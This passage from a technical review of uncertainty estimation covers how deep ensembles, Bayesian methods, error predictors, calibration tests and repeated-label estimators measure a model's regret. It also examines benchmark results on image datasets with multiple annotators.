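### The charge that current methods are incomplete

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that widely used estimates of epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete". Waegeman is also an author of the paper by Paplhám and colleagues. The argument, which they revised in February 2026, starts from the expected squared error of a trained model at an input:

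noise + bias² + data variance + training variance.

Bias is the gap between the true mean and the average prediction over all the models that training could have produced. Part of it is approximation error, which exists because the model class does not contain the truth. The rest is estimation bias, which comes from finite data and from regularisation, the constraints that keep a model from fitting noise. Flexible networks can in principle remove the approximation error, but they cannot be trained without some regularisation.

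Data variance is how much the prediction would change with a different training set of the same size. Training variance, which the paper calls procedural uncertainty, is how much the prediction changes with the random seed when the data stay the same. Everything except the noise counts as epistemic uncertainty.

The members of a deep ensemble are all trained on the same data, so their spread measures only training variance. Averaging M members reduces that variance to 1/M of its value for a single member. The spread therefore mainly measures a source of error that averaging has already reduced. It is still useful if it is large where the other errors are large.

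Bias causes a further problem in regression networks that predict both a mean and a noise variance, because errors in the predicted mean can be counted as noise. Jiménez and colleagues give the expected noise estimate as the true noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the mean is off by 0.5, the expected estimate is 0.26. A total-uncertainty rule with ε = 0.2 would still abstain, because total uncertainty includes the noise estimate. The regret rule excludes that estimate, and the error with it, so it answers. Total uncertainty can therefore be the safer score when ensemble members share errors, even for someone who cares only about regret.

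### Retraining as a yardstick

To measure how much of the variance each method captures, Jiménez and colleagues built a "reference distribution". They drew 20 training sets from a known process and trained 10 networks on each. The variance across all 200 networks is the total, the variance among networks trained on the same set is the training part, and the remainder is the data part. The process was an oscillating curve, which Paplhám and colleagues later adapted for their one-dimensional example.

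They also used records of New York taxi trips to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. They couldn't draw fresh training sets for this task, so they split 1.2 million trips into 100 separate sets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each.

The table compares the average variance under the reference with each method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A bootstrap ensemble trains each member on a random sample of the data. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws weights from the posterior by simulating a path through weight space.

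| Method | Curve, 100 examples | Curve, 500 examples | Taxi trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.014 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.115 |

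The deep ensemble's variance was 17% of the reference variance with 100 examples, 31% with 500, and 64% on the taxi data. The training part of the taxi variance was 0.0096, close to the ensemble's 0.0083, which fits the argument that the ensemble measures this part. Resampling the data in the bootstrap ensemble made almost no difference.

Bias was the larger omission. On the curve with 100 examples, the deep ensemble's average deviation from the true mean was 0.147, so its mean squared bias was at least 0.022, three times its estimated variance. Jiménez and colleagues also found that bias was largely uncorrelated with the epistemic estimates. Training variance and data variance, however, were strongly correlated across inputs. An ensemble's spread may therefore rank inputs reasonably well by variance, even when it is too low to compare with δ, but it is a poor indicator of bias.

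Jiménez and colleagues write that all the methods fall below the reference, and they advise users to treat the estimates as lower bounds. But with 100 examples, three of the methods have averages above the reference variance: variational inference is about twice as high, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo about 50 times and the Laplace approximation about 100 times. The true function is a sine wave, so even a model that always predicted 0 would have a squared regret of at most 1. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's estimate of 2 and the Laplace approximation's estimate of 4 are therefore no better founded than the ensemble's 0.007, though they cause needless abstentions instead of missed errors. The Laplace run used a fixed prior and a fixed noise setting, so its high estimate may be due more to those settings than to the method.

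### The Bayesian reply

The strongest defence of the Bayesian estimate is that an exact posterior with the right prior does account for bias. For example, if we observe an unknown mean μ once, with a noise variance of 1 and a normal prior on μ with mean 0 and variance 1, the Bayesian prediction is half the observation and the posterior variance is 0.5.

For a fixed μ, this prediction averages μ/2, so its squared bias is μ²/4. Its variance over repeated observations is 1/4. Under the prior, μ² averages 1, so the expected regret is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, which equals the posterior variance. Retraining on fresh data would capture only the variance of 1/4. A correct posterior can therefore have a larger variance than the reference distribution, and a method that matched the reference would miss half of the regret in this example.

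This defence depends on how accurate the prior is. If μ is 3, the squared bias is 2.25 and the average regret is 2.5, but the posterior variance is still 0.5. Jiménez and colleagues object that for large networks the choice of prior over the weights becomes quite arbitrary. The defence is even weaker for deep ensembles, because nobody chose a prior for them and their spread only loosely approximates a posterior.

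Alamri and colleagues answer differently, by separating the two questions. They derive a risk in which one term is the disagreement between members and another, which they call grounding, is the distance between the average prediction and reality. Under squared loss, grounding is the realised regret of the averaged prediction. On this view, disagreement is a legitimate quantity, but people have relied on it to measure more than it can. They also report that Sale and colleagues, in a 2026 paper, attribute the alleged failures to particular mathematical frameworks rather than to the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty itself.

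Both answers are stronger as defenses of the concepts than of the practice. Computing the grounding term requires the true distribution, so a user who has only the ensemble members' predictions still cannot detect an error that the members share. Detecting it requires labels from outside the training set.

### Epistemic calibration

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, June 2026) proposed a way to use such labels with second-order models. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for such methods, defines these models as mapping an input to a distribution over label distributions. An ensemble is a simple case that puts equal weight on each member's prediction.

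Ordinary calibration requires that 70% of the inputs given a probability of 0.7 have label 1. Epistemic calibration applies the same test to finer groups, each containing all inputs for which the members give the same set of predictions, such as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The model is epistemically calibrated if, in every group, the share of inputs with label 1 equals the members' average prediction. Among inputs with an average prediction of 0.5, for example, a model's average may be too high where the members agree and too low where they differ. If these errors cancel, the model passes the ordinary test at 0.5 but fails the epistemic one.

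Hoarau proves that the condition holds if and only if, in every group, the members' average squared distance from r equals their variance. By the identity given above, with r in place of π, the two quantities differ by (r − p̄)², which is zero exactly when r = p̄.

The test uses held-out data with ordinary labels.

1. Cluster the inputs by the members' predictions, since exact matches are rare.
2. In each cluster, compute the share of inputs with label 1 and the average squared distance of the members' mean predictions from that share.
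3. Subtract the average variance that the members report in that cluster, and take the absolute value.
4. Average the results over clusters, weighted by their size.

Hoarau calls the result the expected epistemic calibration error. If all members give 0.6 and the label is 1 in only 10% of cases, the cluster contributes an error of 0.25, so the test can detect an error that all members share, which measuring their disagreement would not. With many members, the clusters become sparse. In a simulation with 10,000 test inputs, about 200 clusters gave the best agreement with the true error.

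On a simple problem with two overlapping Gaussian classes, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated. Random forests were the worst calibrated of the ensemble and Bayesian methods, though their error fell from 0.07 with 10 training points to 0.007 with more than 50. Hoarau then turned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into ten tasks, each separating one class from the rest. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a last-layer Laplace approximation had errors of about 0.01 or less, and random forests about 0.04. Bayesian logistic regression's error was close to zero on nine tasks but 0.24 on the truck task.

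The low errors are weaker evidence than they seem. The measure is squared, so an error of 0.01 corresponds to a gap of about 0.1 between p̄ and r. In each CIFAR-10 task, nine in ten images are outside the target class. A model that ignored the image and always gave the target class a probability of 0.1 would have no calibration error and be right 90% of the time, about as often as the three deep methods, which were right 88% to 92% of the time.

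Hoarau presents the proposal as complementary to the position paper, arguing that bias may be impossible to estimate globally but that a calibrated model can be trusted locally. "Locally" refers to groups of inputs with the same predictions. Suppose all members give 0.6 to six messages, of which one has a true probability of 0.1 and five have 0.7. The true probabilities average 0.6, so the group is calibrated, but the first message has a squared regret of 0.25 and an estimated one of zero.

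Calibration of this kind also does not show that the variance is the right size for the regret rule. For example, in each of three large groups of messages, the members might give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so the estimated regret is 0.107.

| True probabilities in the group | Share with label 1 | Average squared regret |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A third each at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.107 |
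| Half at 0 and half at 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All three groups pass Hoarau's test, but with δ = 0.05 the filter should answer on the first and abstain on the other two. The regret rule requires a stronger condition, that the members' variance match the variance of the true probabilities within each group. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) describes second-order Platt scaling, a correction meant to meet this condition. It takes the mean and variance from any ensemble or Bayesian network and adjusts both after training. Fitting the variance requires more than one label per message, because with single labels, half are 1 and half are 0 in all three groups.

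## Learning regret from observed errors and repeated labels

An error that all ensemble members share does not show in their disagreement, but it raises the model's loss on new labelled data. We can therefore estimate regret directly from those losses. However, a loss also contains noise, and separating regret from noise usually takes more than one label per input.

### Predicting the loss and subtracting the noise

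*DEUP*, which stands for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, estimates regret in three steps.

1. Run the trained model on labelled examples that were not in its training set, and record the loss on each.
2. Fit a second model, the error predictor e(x), to these losses by least squares. The best least-squares prediction is an average, so e(x) estimates the conditional risk r(x).
3. Subtract an estimate a(x) of the Bayes risk, which gives u(x) = e(x) − a(x).

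If both estimates are exact, u(x) is the realised regret of this model. The calculation uses no prior, and it counts errors from misspecification in full. The examples must be new to the model because its losses on its training data are too low.

The way to estimate a(x) depends on the data. If the labels contain no noise, a(x) is zero. If several outcomes can be observed at the same input, the sample variance of those outcomes estimates the noise under squared loss. Another model fitted to these variances can then estimate a(x) at other inputs. Biologists already repeat assays for this purpose. If neither case applies, *DEUP* sets a(x) to zero and treats e(x) as a cautious upper estimate of the regret, which is reasonable for ranking inputs when the noise is about the same everywhere.

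A one-dimensional example shows what the second model adds. A Gaussian process fitted to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2 has an uncertainty band that is too narrow in the gap to contain the true function. If five more labelled points are added to the training set, the refitted process has almost no uncertainty anywhere, and there is no record of how wrong the first one was. The error predictor instead uses such points to learn how large the first process's errors were at each level of predicted variance, and widens the band accordingly.

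In a noisy version of the example, the difference between the two fitted parts was negative in places. Regret cannot be negative, so a user would have to clip these values at zero. Clipping does not correct the opposite error, where a(x) is too low and noise is counted as regret.

### When the training set keeps growing

The method was designed mainly for learners that choose which examples to label next. Such a learner needs no separate validation set, because each new example is out-of-sample until the model is retrained on it. But retraining makes the recorded loss out of date. The loss at an input x may be large before the model trains on its label and small afterwards, so the same x would have two different targets.

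*DEUP* therefore gives the error predictor information about the training set as well as the input. The extra features are the estimated density of training inputs around x, the variance that a Gaussian process or an ensemble estimates at x, and a bit indicating whether x is in the training set. The learner gets its first losses by repeatedly training on part of its initial data and recording the losses on the rest.

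The main image experiment used the same features. Lahlou and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The network had ten separate yes/no outputs, one per class, so the loss on a house number was well defined because the correct answer was "no" for every class. To produce errors on unfamiliar images, they trained copies of the network on eight of the ten classes and recorded the losses on the other two.

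| Score | Rank correlation with the loss on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.287 |
| Error predictor, image only | 0.352 |
| Variance feature on its own | 0.378 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.381 |
| Error predictor with density, variance and the bit | 0.426 |

The error predictor ranked the losses best, but only with the extra features. Given just the image, it did worse than the ensemble. The experiment also left out the method's third step, the subtraction, so it did not test how well that step works. Leaving it out made no difference on house numbers, because each image has only one correct answer and the whole loss is regret.

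A good ranking is enough to meet a coverage target, but the regret rule with a fixed δ also needs estimates of the right size. In a test on the combined effects of cancer drugs, intervals meant to contain 68% of outcomes contained 36% with the error predictor and 11% with an ensemble. The error predictor's estimates were closer to the right size than the ensemble's, but still much too small.

### What observed losses leave out

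Without a noise estimate, the method returns total risk instead of regret. A filter that marks the shop's newsletter as junk has an expected 0/1 loss of 0.4 and no regret. With a(x) = 0 and δ = 0.1, the filter abstains because the method counts the whole 0.4 as regret. The regret rule is then the same as Chow's rule with a learned risk.

Losses can also be observed only for labelled messages. If no labelled message has more than ten links, the error predictor, like the filter, has to extrapolate to the message with forty links. The density feature may help by flagging that message as unusual, but the size of the error is still a guess.

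Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, identified a further limit that applies even where labels are plentiful. A model that gives label 1 a probability of f already implies an expected loss, which under squared loss is f(1 − f). They asked when a separate loss predictor can do better than this self-estimate. The actual loss differs from it by

(y − f)² − f(1 − f) = (y − f)(1 − 2f).

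To predict this difference, the loss predictor has to find inputs on which y − f does not average to zero. The model's probabilities are systematically too high or too low on those inputs, so anyone who can find them can also correct the model. Gollakota and colleagues prove that if a loss predictor lowers the mean squared error of the self-estimate by some amount, the model has a calibration error of at least half that amount on a group the loss predictor can identify. They also prove a converse: a suitable calibration error of size β allows an improvement of at least β².

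In Gollakota and colleagues' experiments on credit defaults and bank marketing, loss predictors had a clear advantage over poorly calibrated models such as naive Bayes, but a negligible one over logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated.

Once a model is calibrated on every group that the error predictor can identify, e(x) equals f(1 − f), so any information that u(x) adds to f must come from the noise estimate. At f = 0.5, for example, the squared loss is 0.25 whichever label occurs. Recorded losses, however many there are, therefore cannot distinguish a true probability of 0.5, where all of the loss is noise, from one of 0.98, where the noise is 0.02 and the regret is 0.23.

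Two situations are more favourable for training an error predictor. A model is often badly calibrated on data that differ from its training set, such as the house numbers, so its losses there contain new information. The error predictor may also have inputs the model lacks. For example, a hospital that buys a scan-reading model can predict the model's errors partly from patients' medical histories.

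### Why a second label helps

Suppose we have two labels, y₁ and y₂, drawn independently for the same input, and a prediction f from a model trained on other data. Let π be the true probability of label 1. Because the labels are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[(f − y₁)(f − y₂)] = (f − π)(f − π) = (f − π)².

This is the realised regret under squared loss. The noise in y₁ is unrelated to the noise in y₂, so it averages out, but the model's error appears in both factors and remains. For numerical labels, the same formula holds with π replaced by the true mean.

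Take a true probability of 0.9 and a prediction of 0.55.

| Labels | Probability | Product | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 0.81 | 0.2025 | 0.1640 |
| One of each | 0.18 | −0.2475 | −0.0446 |
| Both 0 | 0.01 | 0.3025 | 0.0030 |

The contributions add up to the regret, (0.55 − 0.9)² = 0.1225. Using one label twice instead gives 0.2125, which is the regret plus the noise of 0.09.

When each input has two labels, the subtraction in *DEUP* also gives this product. The average squared error is ½[(f − y₁)² + (f − y₂)²] and the sample variance is ½(y₁ − y₂)², so subtracting the variance from the error leaves (f − y₁)(f − y₂). One could therefore fit a single model to the products and avoid the mismatch between separately fitted estimates of error and variance.

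A single pair gives a poor estimate of the regret at its own input. In the example, the product is never close to the regret of 0.1225, and it is negative in 18% of cases, although regret cannot be negative. The product's standard deviation is 0.17, so its average over 100 similar inputs has a standard error of about 0.017. This is precise enough to establish that the group's average regret exceeds a δ of 0.05, but the average does not identify which inputs have high regret.

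A user with a regret budget needs only the average regret on accepted inputs. To estimate it, the user can draw a random sample of those inputs, obtain two labels for each, and average the products of the two prediction errors. This estimate requires no assumption about the prior or the model class.

The formula extends to several classes under the Brier loss if we compute the product for each class and add the results. The expectation of any quantity computed from k independent yes/no labels is a polynomial in π of degree at most k. Regret under squared loss has degree two, so two labels are enough. But regret under 0/1 loss has a kink at π = 0.5 and regret under log loss contains logarithms, so neither is a polynomial, and no fixed number of labels gives an unbiased estimate of either.

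### Higher-order calibration

The previous section ended with three groups of messages that all pass Hoarau's test, although their average regrets are 0, 0.107 and 0.25. The groups differ in how often two labels for the same message disagree. This happens in 50% of pairs when every true probability is 0.5, in 29% when the probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in equal shares, and never when they are all 0 or 1.

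*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) builds a general theory on this observation. Its example is a model that gives many X-rays a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. Suppose two doctors label each scan 1 if they think it needs a cast and 0 if they don't. If every scan is ambiguous, the pairs of labels are spread evenly over 00, 01, 10 and 11. If half the scans clearly need a cast and the other half clearly do not, only 00 and 11 occur. With one label per scan, both cases give an even split of 0s and 1s.

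The theory applies to second-order models such as ensembles, which output a mixture of label distributions. Such a model is higher-order calibrated if, for each mixture it outputs, the true label distributions of all inputs that receive it together form that mixture. The correct output is a single distribution of 50% for the ambiguous scans and an equal mixture of 0% and 100% for the clear scans.

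Nobody observes the true distributions, so Ahdritz and colleagues define a version that can be checked with k independent labels per input. Each set of k labels becomes a histogram, such as "two of three doctors said yes". A model is kth-order calibrated if it predicts the right distribution of histograms in every group. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and as k grows it approaches the full condition. The remaining gap is the average distance the predicted distributions must move to match the true ones. It is at most K/(2√k) for K possible labels, or 0.1 for yes/no labels with k = 100.

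Under the full condition, the model's noise estimate equals the average true noise in the group, and its epistemic part equals the average divergence of the true distributions from their mean. In this report's terms, expected regret then equals the group's average realised regret. This requires no assumption about the true distribution, so it is the strongest link so far between the score in the regret rule and the quantity it is supposed to measure. But the link holds only for group averages, so a scan with a large regret may get the same estimate as many scans in its group that have none.

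### How many labels it takes

The simplest way to reach kth-order calibration starts from an ordinary trained classifier. Divide the inputs into groups with similar predictions, collect k labels for each of N inputs in a group, and output the observed collection of histograms as the mixture. To come within a distance t of the correct distribution with 95% probability, it is enough that

N ≥ 2(0.69 H + 3)/t²,

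where H is the number of possible histograms. For yes/no labels H is k + 1, so with t = 0.1 a group needs about 1,000 inputs with two labels each or 2,100 with ten. With ten classes, the number of histograms rises from 55 for two labels to 92,378 for ten, and the bound rises from about 8,200 inputs per group to 12.8 million.

These are worst-case figures, and answering a narrower question can require far fewer pairs. For yes/no labels, Ahdritz and colleagues' general bound requires about 74,000 pairs to estimate a group's average noise, π(1 − π), to within 0.025. But that noise is half the rate at which the two labels in a pair disagree, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for estimating a rate, requires only 738 pairs to estimate the noise to the same precision.

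They tested the method on FER+, a set of 36,000 face photographs, each labeled for emotion by ten people. The table gives the average error of the noise estimate, measured as entropy in nats. In the second method, a network learns to predict the histograms directly.

| Labels per image | Grouping after training | Network trained on histograms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.349 | 0.418 |
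| 3 | 0.217 | 0.369 |
| 4 | 0.139 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 0.041 | not reported |

A histogram of one label has no entropy, so the model in the first row estimates zero noise, and its error is the full average noise of about 0.6. Histograms of only a few labels also understate entropy, so the second label removes less than half of the error. The error with ten labels is low partly because the "true" distribution of each image is itself the histogram of its ten labels.

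On CIFAR-10H, which has labels from at least 50 people for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the error in estimating label noise was 0.307 with two labels per image and 0.026 with fifty. An ensemble of eight networks trained without repeated labels had an error of 0.308. It is hard to tell from this comparison whether a second label adds anything, because both the two-label and ensemble errors are larger than the average true entropy of 0.17 reported in the same paper. Always estimating zero noise should therefore have given a smaller error than either method. The figures may use different units or averages, which would need to be resolved before they can be compared.

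### Training a model to predict pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, had already studied the case of two labels. They train a model to predict two labels for each input, giving it the first before it predicts the second. The labels are independent given the input, so the first is of no use to a model that already has the right probabilities. It does help a model that cannot tell apart inputs with different probabilities. The title compares the model to a student who looks at a neighbour's answer only when unsure.

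For a response y, the variance estimate is

V(y | x) = p(y | x) [p(y | y, x) − p(y | x)],

where p(y | y, x) is the probability of y as the second label after y has occurred as the first. Suppose a filter gives a group of long messages a junk probability of 0.5. If every message in the group really has a probability of 0.5, a first verdict of "junk" leaves the second at 0.5, and V is zero. If half the messages have a probability of 0.98 and half 0.02, a first verdict of "junk" raises the second to 0.961. V is then 0.5 × 0.461, or 0.23, which is the average squared regret in the group.

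Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model is calibrated on pairs, V equals the average squared error of its probabilities on any set of inputs selected by its outputs. The regret rule selects inputs this way, because the model answers wherever V is at most δ. V therefore equals the model's true average regret on the inputs it answers, as long as the calibration holds.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10H and on a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels. The competing methods trained on the same labels but treated the two labels in each pair as separate examples. SNGP is a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process. Squared errors are summed over classes, so they are regrets under the Brier loss.

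| Method | Estimated, standard | Actual, standard | Estimated, harder | Actual, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

When the task became harder, the ensemble's regret nearly tripled, but its estimate of that regret did not change. Pair prediction's estimate rose with the regret, with almost no loss of accuracy. Two labels work well here because squared error needs only two, whereas the entropy estimates in the previous experiment need many. The pair models sometimes overfit and produced negative variances, which Johnson and colleagues discouraged with a penalty during training.

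A model that is badly calibrated on pairs can still be corrected with held-out pairs. The correction divides the product (f − y₁)(f − y₂) for each pair by the variance the model reported, with a small floor to avoid dividing by zero. These ratios average about 1 if the reported variances are right and about 2 if they are half the true size. Multiplying the reported variances by an upper confidence limit for this average gives intervals for the true probabilities that are valid for any true distribution. Single labels do not allow this without further assumptions. The intervals are wide, extending 0.45 on either side of the prediction at the 95% level when the correction factor is 1 and the variance is 0.01. The 95% coverage is for randomly drawn inputs and is not guaranteed for any particular input.

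Johnson and colleagues use the same two probabilities to decide when to reject generated text. They divide p(y | x) by p(y | y, x) and discard a response if the ratio is too low. For a calibrated model, the share of responses that are impossible under the true distribution is at most one minus the average ratio. When they trained a small language model to make true statements about digits of π, the share of false statements was usually slightly below this limit. Some malformed responses had ratios far above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. The rule controls a different quantity from regret, because a response that is very unlikely but possible does not count as an error.

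### Repeated measurements

Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues extended pair prediction to numerical outcomes in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (2025). Their network predicts a mean and a variance, then receives an outcome as an additional input and predicts again. The covariance between the two predicted outcomes equals the variance of the true means among inputs that the network cannot distinguish. They also proved that training on the same outcome twice makes this covariance equal to the total variance, so the second outcome must be collected separately rather than copied from the first.

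Experimental scientists often have repeated measurements already. Foglia and colleagues used wind-tunnel recordings of the forces on a wing section, and took separate random samples from each ten-second recording as the two outcomes. They trained the network at four wind speeds between 7.3 and 14.1 metres per second and tested it at 4.7. The average covariance rose about thirteenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0117, while the share of variance explained fell from 99% to 83%. The rise varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0098.

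With recordings of drone noise, the covariance rose by 49% on three-blade rotors when the training data included two, four and five blades. It rose by 139% on two-blade rotors when they lay outside the training range. A larger rise outside the training range is sensible, but the theorems do not guarantee it. They assume a calibrated model, and calibration on the training distribution does not carry over to new conditions. Pairs of labels have the same limitation as recorded losses, since both exist only where someone has collected labels.

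### The price of a second label, and where none exists

With a fixed budget, labelling every input twice halves the number of inputs. CIFAR-10H, for example, took more than 500,000 judgements for only 10,000 images. But the product estimator and the grouping method use pairs of labels only in a held-out set, so a user can train on single labels and spend the rest of the budget on a few thousand pairs. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how best to divide a budget between more inputs and more labels per input. Labels are cheapest when they come from another model, because a large model that teaches a smaller one can label the same input any number of times.

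The labels also have to be independent. If they are not, the average product is

(f − π)² + Cov(y₁, y₂ | x),

and any positive covariance looks like regret. Asking the same recipient twice about the newsletter would probably produce the same verdict both times. With π = 0.6 and a perfect prediction of 0.6, the products would then average 0.24, all of it noise. Doctors who see each other's notes create the same problem, as do repeated readings from a sensor with an offset that changes between recordings.

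A bias common to all labellers has the opposite effect. If most radiologists miss the same kind of fracture, a model that reproduces their opinions has no regret measured against those opinions, however many we collect. Repeated labels let us estimate how far the model's predictions are from the labellers' opinions, which may differ from the outcome that matters.

Many outcomes can't be labeled twice. A patient either survives an operation or does not, and a borrower either repays a particular loan or defaults on it. Ahdritz and colleagues name health outcomes as a case their method cannot handle. We could instead pair two similar patients, and the product would then estimate (f₁ − π₁)(f₂ − π₂). This is close to the regret only if similar patients have similar true probabilities, the kind of assumption that repeated labels were meant to avoid. The regret rule suits medical prognosis and credit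 scoring well, but regret can rarely be measured this way in those fields.

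## Tests of regret estimates against known or repeated labels

Testing a regret estimate requires the realised regret at each test input, and therefore the true label probabilities. A simulation provides these exactly, and on real data many labels for the same input can approximate them.

### The regret–coverage curve

Researchers can use any uncertainty score to choose which inputs a model answers. To evaluate a score, they sort the test inputs by it, accept the share κ with the lowest scores, and average the realised regret of the accepted inputs. The regret–coverage curve plots this average against κ, and researchers summarise the curve by the area under it. With N test inputs, the area is the mean of the averages at coverages 1/N, 2/N, …, 1.

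The lowest possible area for a given predictor comes from sorting by the realised regret itself. A random order gives, on average, an area equal to the predictor's mean regret. The normalised area puts each score on this scale:

(area − ideal area) / (random area − ideal area).

It is 0 for the ideal order, 1 for a random one, and above 1 for an order worse than random. The table applies it to the five equally common kinds of message from the section on the rejection cost, whose regrets are 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30.

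| Order of acceptance | Average regret at coverages 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 | Area | Normalised area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0, 0.010, 0.020, 0.040, 0.092 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Kinds with 0.02 and 0.10 swapped | 0, 0.050, 0.047, 0.040, 0.092 | 0.046 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.092 throughout | 0.092 | 1 |
| Reversed | 0.300, 0.200, 0.147, 0.115, 0.092 | 0.171 | 2.32 |

Mistakes on the inputs accepted first add the most to the area, because they count at every coverage and are averaged with few other inputs when coverage is low. A variant of the area reduces this effect by dividing by the number of all test inputs instead of the number accepted. In the 2026 benchmark described below, the two versions ranked methods almost identically, except under the Brier loss on one dataset.

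The area depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. It therefore tests whether a score can be used to meet a coverage target, but it doesn't test whether the score can be compared with a fixed δ.

### A simulation with the correct prior

Franc and Paplham tested their regret rule on simulated cubic regression. In each trial, they drew the coefficients of a cubic polynomial from a normal prior, with a variance of 1 for the intercept and 0.1 for the other three. The inputs and noise were the same as in their straight-line example. They compared the regret rule with the total-uncertainty rule and with a plug-in rule fitted by maximum likelihood, and averaged the area over 3,000 trials for each training set size. They gave all three rules the noise formula, so the plug-in rule ordered inputs by noise alone.

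The regret rule had the lowest area at every sample size. With few examples, the total-uncertainty rule was almost as good, because expected regret then accounts for most of the differences in total uncertainty. Before any data arrive, the expected regret at x is the prior variance of the curve's height, 1 + 0.1(x² + x⁴ + x⁶), which rises from 1 at x = 0 to 9.4 at x = 2 or −2. The noise variance only rises from 1.5 at x = −2 to 4.1 at x = 2. Both rules therefore accept the middle of the range first and the tails last.

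More data reduces expected regret but not noise, so ranking inputs by total uncertainty becomes closer to ranking them by noise. Noise increases from left to right for almost all inputs, so the total-uncertainty rule first accepts the leftmost ones, where there are few training examples and the cubic is poorly determined.

The regret rule had to win this simulation, barring a programming error or too few trials. For any training set and any coverage, accepting the inputs with the lowest E(x, D) minimises the posterior average of the regret. The true curves came from the same prior that the learner used, so over many trials the posterior averages had to match the realised regrets. The simulation shows how the rule's advantage changes with sample size, but it cannot show how the rule performs with a wrong prior or an approximate posterior, and every neural network has at least one of these.

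### Fourteen methods on images with repeated labels

Paplhám and colleagues ran the first broad test on real images. They tested fourteen methods from the *probly* library, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, a last-layer Laplace approximation, variational inference and SNGP, and added a fifteenth on some datasets. For each test image, they treated the distribution of the annotators' labels as the true label distribution and computed the realised regret against it.

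The data came from three sources:

- CIFAR-10H, with about fifty labels per image, served as a test set. The networks learned from separate CIFAR-10 images with one label each.
- DCIC is a collection of image datasets with several labels per image. The benchmark used eight of them, with subjects such as plankton, tree species and microscope images. Here the networks learned either from the annotators' full distribution or from the majority label.
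- APPA-REAL contains photographs of faces, with several people's guesses of each person's age. The loss was the absolute error in years.

The benchmark ranked the methods by the normalised regret area of their epistemic estimates, and then by three more familiar tests. Out-of-distribution detection uses the estimates to separate test images from images from a different distribution. Active learning uses them to choose which images to label next. Selective prediction uses them to order images by risk instead of regret.

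The table gives the Spearman correlation between the regret ranking and each of the others. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The first row compares two regret rankings from different random seeds, which shows how reproducible the ranking is. All figures use log loss except those for APPA-REAL. The DCIC figures are for networks trained on the annotators' distributions and exclude three datasets on which the rankings from different seeds did not agree significantly.

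| Regret ranking compared with | CIFAR-10H | DCIC, median | DCIC, range | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret ranking from another seed | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Detection of similar foreign images | 0.18 | not tested | not tested | 0.64 |
| Detection of very different images | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.05 to 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.26 to 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.98 | 0.92 |

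With so few methods, a correlation below about 0.5 can't be statistically distinguished from zero. Only one of the correlations with foreign-image detection is clearly above 0.5, and none of the correlations with active learning is close to it. The benchmark therefore can't rule out a weak relation, but a good result on foreign-image detection or active learning is poor evidence that a method can find regret.

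A method can do well on one test and badly on the other. DDU uses the density of a network's internal features as its epistemic estimate. Averaged over the eight DCIC datasets, it scored a foreign image above an ordinary one in 92% of pairs, the best result of the fifteen methods. A density estimate should do well at detection, because the ideal detection score is a ratio of densities. But DDU's normalised regret area was 0.95, barely better than a random order. Variational inference detected foreign images no better than chance, with 50% of pairs in the right order, but had the second-lowest regret area, 0.51.

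The regret ranking also depends on the choice of loss. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings under log, Brier and 0/1 loss correlated with each other at only 0.25 to 0.44. On DCIC, the median correlation between the log and Brier rankings was 0.79 for networks trained on the annotators' distributions, compared with 0.40 for networks trained on single labels.

### Why selective prediction gives nearly the same ranking

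Selective prediction and the regret task rank the methods similarly because, on most of these datasets, the images with the highest risk also have the highest regret. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the typical method's risk, and its rank correlation with risk across images was 0.99. A score that ranks images well by one must therefore also rank them well by the other.

This depends on how good the predictor is. Single labels don't show how ambiguous each image is, so much of the log loss of a network trained on them is avoidable. When Paplhám and colleagues trained on the annotators' label distributions instead, the median share of regret on the DCIC datasets fell from 59% to 37%, and its correlation with risk fell from 0.95 to 0.76.

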